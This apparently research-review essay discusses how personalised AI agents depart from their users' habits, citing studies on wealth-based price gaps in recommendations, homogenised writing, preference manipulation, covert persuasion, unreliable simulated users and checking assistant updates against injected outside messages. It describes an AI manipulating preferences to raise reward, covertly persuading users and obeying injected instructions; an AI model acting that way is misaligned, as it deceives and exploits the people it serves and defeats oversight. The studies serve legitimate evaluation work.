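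### Agents that spend more for wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with personal information when nobody stands to gain from their recommendations. The researchers gave 13 models a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and similar lists of health insurance plans and doctoral programmes. The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent searched a list and recommended five options.

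Every Alex made the same requests. Some asked only for a flight, while others asked for the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. The researchers then measured the gap between the average price $\bar P$ of what the agent recommended to the 16 wealthy users and to the 16 poor ones:

$$\Delta = \bar P_{\text{wealthy}} - \bar P_{\text{poor}}$$

They repeated this under fourteen data conditions. In one, the agent had no information about the user. The table shows the dollar gap for flights in the other thirteen.

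| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines of ten emails | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Any two of the emails | 68 | 248 | 175 |
| Any four | 53 | 122 | 129 |
| Any six | 37 | 111 | 112 |
| Any eight | 17 | 67 | 83 |
| All ten | 23 | 59 | 91 |
| Full profile, in the prompt | 153 | 136 | 249 |
| Full profile, on request | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| Profile without finances | −11 | 4 | 17 |
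| Profile without employment | 117 | 224 | 197 |
| Profile without health | 92 | 176 | 155 |
| Profile without life events | 113 | 214 | 178 |
| Profile without neighbourhood | 119 | 214 | 178 |

Hiding financial information almost closed the gap, but hiding anything else usually made little difference or widened it. For example, hiding employment information raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. Agents that could open only two emails often produced a larger gap than those that could open all ten, probably because they chose the financial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of these trials.

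Most of the change came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, informed agents recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor users. The insurance they recommended was $172 a month more expensive for wealthy users and $14 a month cheaper for poor users.

A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so the price gap alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off. Requests for the cheapest flight are clearer evidence. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, and it seldom mentioned weighing anything besides price. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of only about $20 on the same request. A dollar limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

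Priyanshu and colleagues used invented people, single requests and only two levels of wealth, so the gaps could be smaller for real users. They also didn't test telling the models not to use the profile. No seller or developer gained anything in this experiment, so the models' own tendencies were enough to produce the effect. If a developer did earn a commission, its agent's bookings might look the same.

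Suppose Mara usually books the cheapest seat, and her agent books a better one after reading that a client has paid a large invoice. She might enjoy the flight and approve. To find out why the agent chose the better seat, the developer can rerun the request with her finances hidden, or with the commission on the booking removed. If the choice changes when the commission is removed, the departure wasn't for her benefit. If it changes when her finances are hidden, the agent should ask whether she wants to spend more in good months. In the meantime, she can give it a price limit.

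### Help that makes people more alike

A language model's tendencies can also push many people in the same direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and changed their essays in different ways. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. In one such correction, a model removed "perhaps" from a student's phrase "perhaps America is not ready".

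The researchers also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. They randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

Personalising an agent makes it favour popular options less, but also narrows the range of what it chooses. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, gave GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed and had it choose one from each pair, for 1,000 users. The model chose popular pages more often than random picks would have. Giving it a description of the user reduced this preference, but its choices then covered fewer topics. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts. A personalised agent's choices for them were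 more distinctive than their own, while a generic agent's were much less distinctive. The personalised agent again chose from a narrower range than the generic one.

Becoming more alike isn't always harmful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to a chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, they also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Similarly, if every freelancer's agent corrected quotes that were too low, the quotes would become more alike because each would be closer to the hours needed.

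Mara can't detect this kind of effect from her own mail. Each softened reply might be an improvement, yet her clients could find that every designer now writes to them the same way. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a tradeoff in which shared assistance may make each person easier to understand while reducing the variety of language across the population. A developer can check for this effect by comparing departures across users. If the agent shifts both blunt and gentle writers' replies towards the one the base model would give a stranger, it is probably following the model's habits instead of each person's wishes.

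### Why approval is a weak test

The agent can also change what its principal approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries achieved this better than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

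Their second example shows the incentive in numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each later one at 100. If the system shows him one at each of $H$ steps and adds up his ratings at the time, the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Leaving Bob alone scores zero on this measure, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead scores higher by converting him, even though he objected at the start.

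Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that all either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious. Using only a person's first preferences can hold them to views they would have outgrown. Using only their last preferences lets the system change those preferences to suit itself. Using the preferences they would have developed without the system rules out any improvement it could have helped them make.

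The most cautious rule they consider accepts a way of acting only if every version of the person, including versions the system itself could bring about, would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. Cancelling Mara's unused subscription would probably pass. Holding her angry reply wouldn't, because she objects at midnight. In the examples of Bob and several others, only doing nothing passes.

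Mara may similarly come to approve of polite replies after her agent has sent them for a year, either because she has learned that they work or because she has got used to them. Her approval would be the same either way, so the developer also needs to know how her views would have developed if the agent had kept copying her.

### How far an agent can change someone's mind

The strongest fear is that an agent could do this without its principal noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested such covert influence on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). One group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without saying it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

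Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is good evidence that an everyday assistant can't easily remake its user's opinions in secret. However, the experiment covered only one policy, which may not have come up often. Mara's agent acts on her habits several times a day, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on habits.

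Mara's agent's flags are closer to the open conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, apparently because they could produce more information faster. A flag that presents evidence for a higher quote may therefore change her mind far more than a departure she hardly notices. That is acceptable if the evidence is good, but it makes her immediate approval a poor measure of the evidence's quality.

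*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. If the agent asks Mara about a departure right after arguing for it, her answer may partly reflect an effect that will soon wear off.

### A trial of the agent's departures

Suppose that clients often ask Mara for small extras, such as one more page, and she usually does them for nothing. Her agent thinks she should charge. A developer could test this as follows:

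1. Before each reply, the copy records what Mara would do without help.
2. If the agent would depart, it logs both options, its reasons, the information it used and anyone else who would gain.
3. If Mara has agreed to include this kind of case, the software chooses at random whether the agent copies her or departs.
4. The developer records what followed, including her income and hours, whether the client complained or came back, and whether she reversed the decision.
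5. A month later, Mara sees what the agent did and how it turned out, without a label saying whether it was a departure. She says whether she would want the same again.

Random choice matters because the agent would otherwise depart mostly in cases where it expected to do well, such as with friendly clients. In a similar design, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning, then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, so reading only the conversations might have suggested that it would push people further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that it would. Only the comparison with people who had no chatbot showed that it brought users closer together.

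The trial should leave out decisions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, because half the time the agent will do what it thinks is worse for her. It should also leave out clear cases such as the unused subscription, where there is little to learn.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that a month later Mara would stand by 50% of the copied replies and 70% of the departures. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs

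$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5(1-0.5)+0.7(1-0.7)\,]}{(0.7-0.5)^2} \approx 90.2$$

That rounds up to 91 cases per group, or 182 in all. If clients ask for four extras a week, the trial takes about 46 weeks. If she would stand by only 60% of the departures, the trial needs 770 cases and takes almost four years. Mara has sent nine angry replies in two years, so collecting 182 of them would take about 40 years. Detecting an effect as small as that of the covert persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues would take about 13,600 cases per group.

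A trial on one person can therefore test only frequent decisions with fairly large effects. For other decisions, the developer has to combine results from many users who agree to take part. The result is an average, as in the feed experiments, and it may not hold for Mara. The agent can start from the average and adjust it as her own results come in.

Cases can also affect each other. A client who has paid for one extra may expect to pay for the next, so it is better to assign clients to groups than to assign individual messages. This leaves fewer independent comparisons, so the trial takes longer. Mara also sees some of the departures, which may change how she judges the copied replies. To measure that effect, a company could give some users a copy-only agent for several months and compare how the two groups' preferences change. It could also ask both groups to price a few jobs without help,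 to check whether people with the more helpful agent are losing the skill.

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe chatbot trials that lasted three to twelve weeks and used established questionnaires on matters such as loneliness and dependence. They warn that participants drop out, and may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Dropouts could make the agent seem better than it is. If freelancers who dislike its departures stop using it, those who remain will report high satisfaction, so the company should also count those who quit.

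### What fidelity scores and simulated users miss

A fidelity score can't replace this trial, because it counts every departure as an error, even one that helped. Within the trial, though, it can be used to check how accurately the copy predicts Mara's replies. If the copy wrongly predicts that Mara would do the extra page for free, its replies don't show what would have happened without the agent's help. Mara should therefore answer some requests herself, so that the developer can check the predictions.

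Developers often use simulated users because they are faster than real ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, examined whether the usual tests of these simulators detect serious faults. They had a model replay the user's part in real sessions where people had worked with agents on websites, games and other products. They then introduced ten faults into the simulated users, such as abandoning the original goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent.

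Three of the four existing sets of tests detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth detected none. All four missed favouritism towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work. A developer using those scores to choose a simulator could pick one that approves nearly anything.

The researchers' own tests detected all ten faults, but they designed those tests with such faults in mind. Their measures of group behaviour failed to identify groups of simulated users that approved broken work in up to half their sessions. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator did best at all three of ranking agents, matching users' overall behaviour and representing individuals.

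Mara's copy has learned from her mail, so a developer can use it as a simulated user to find obvious faults before the trial, but not to decide whether the trial succeeded. If the copy judges that 40 hours is a fair quote because Mara would, it will reject the departure that helps her. If it shares a base model with the agent, as the simulated person and the assistant did in GoalPref-Bench, it may also accept whatever that model tends to favour. It doesn't work the unpaid hours or lose the client, so it can at best predict how she would feel about them.

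### Checking the agent after an update

A successful trial applies to the version of the agent that the developer tested. The developer may later rewrite the agent's instructions so that it asks fewer questions, which could also change when it departs from imitation. *Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) describes a procedure for checking such changes to a personal health assistant. The software runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases and reruns any that fail. It then temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the cause, and may attempt a repair. If no version passes, the assistant keeps its current instructions.

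The team tested this procedure on 29 invented cases involving email, calendars, health and online sales. In most of them, an outside message was meant to make the assistant disclose something private or agree to something its owner hadn't approved. With three models and two deliberately risky changes, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempted updates, twelve for safety and eight because the assistant became less useful. When the team adopted the changes on one of the models, Qwen3-14B, without this check, violations rose from 21 in 140 runs to 39 with one change and 55 with the other.

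In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna, a repair reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none. The assistant also completed all 87 tasks safely, up from 78. A hand-written general rule about the owner's authority did equally well, so a developer should try a clear rule before building anything more elaborate. Even if the 84 runs were independent, zero violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

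The team states several limits. The data were synthetic, the risky changes were fixed in advance, and the developers already knew the kinds of attack. A language model did part of the scoring. Only one case tested whether the assistant would share information when the owner had authorised it, so the results provide little evidence about unnecessary refusals. The procedure gives no statistical guarantee of safety.

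The safety checks cover what the assistant discloses, what it agrees to on its owner's behalf, whose instructions it follows and whether it reports its actions accurately. The measure of usefulness covers whether it completes its tasks, how much time and computing they take, and how often it asks for confirmation. Neither shows whether the owner ends up better off. An update could pass all of these checks and still make Mara's agent charge for extras that she would rather give away. Her developer can also run each new version on the logged cases from her trial. If it would depart in many cases where the old version copied her, or the reverse, the earlier results no longer apply to her agent, and those decisions need a new trial.
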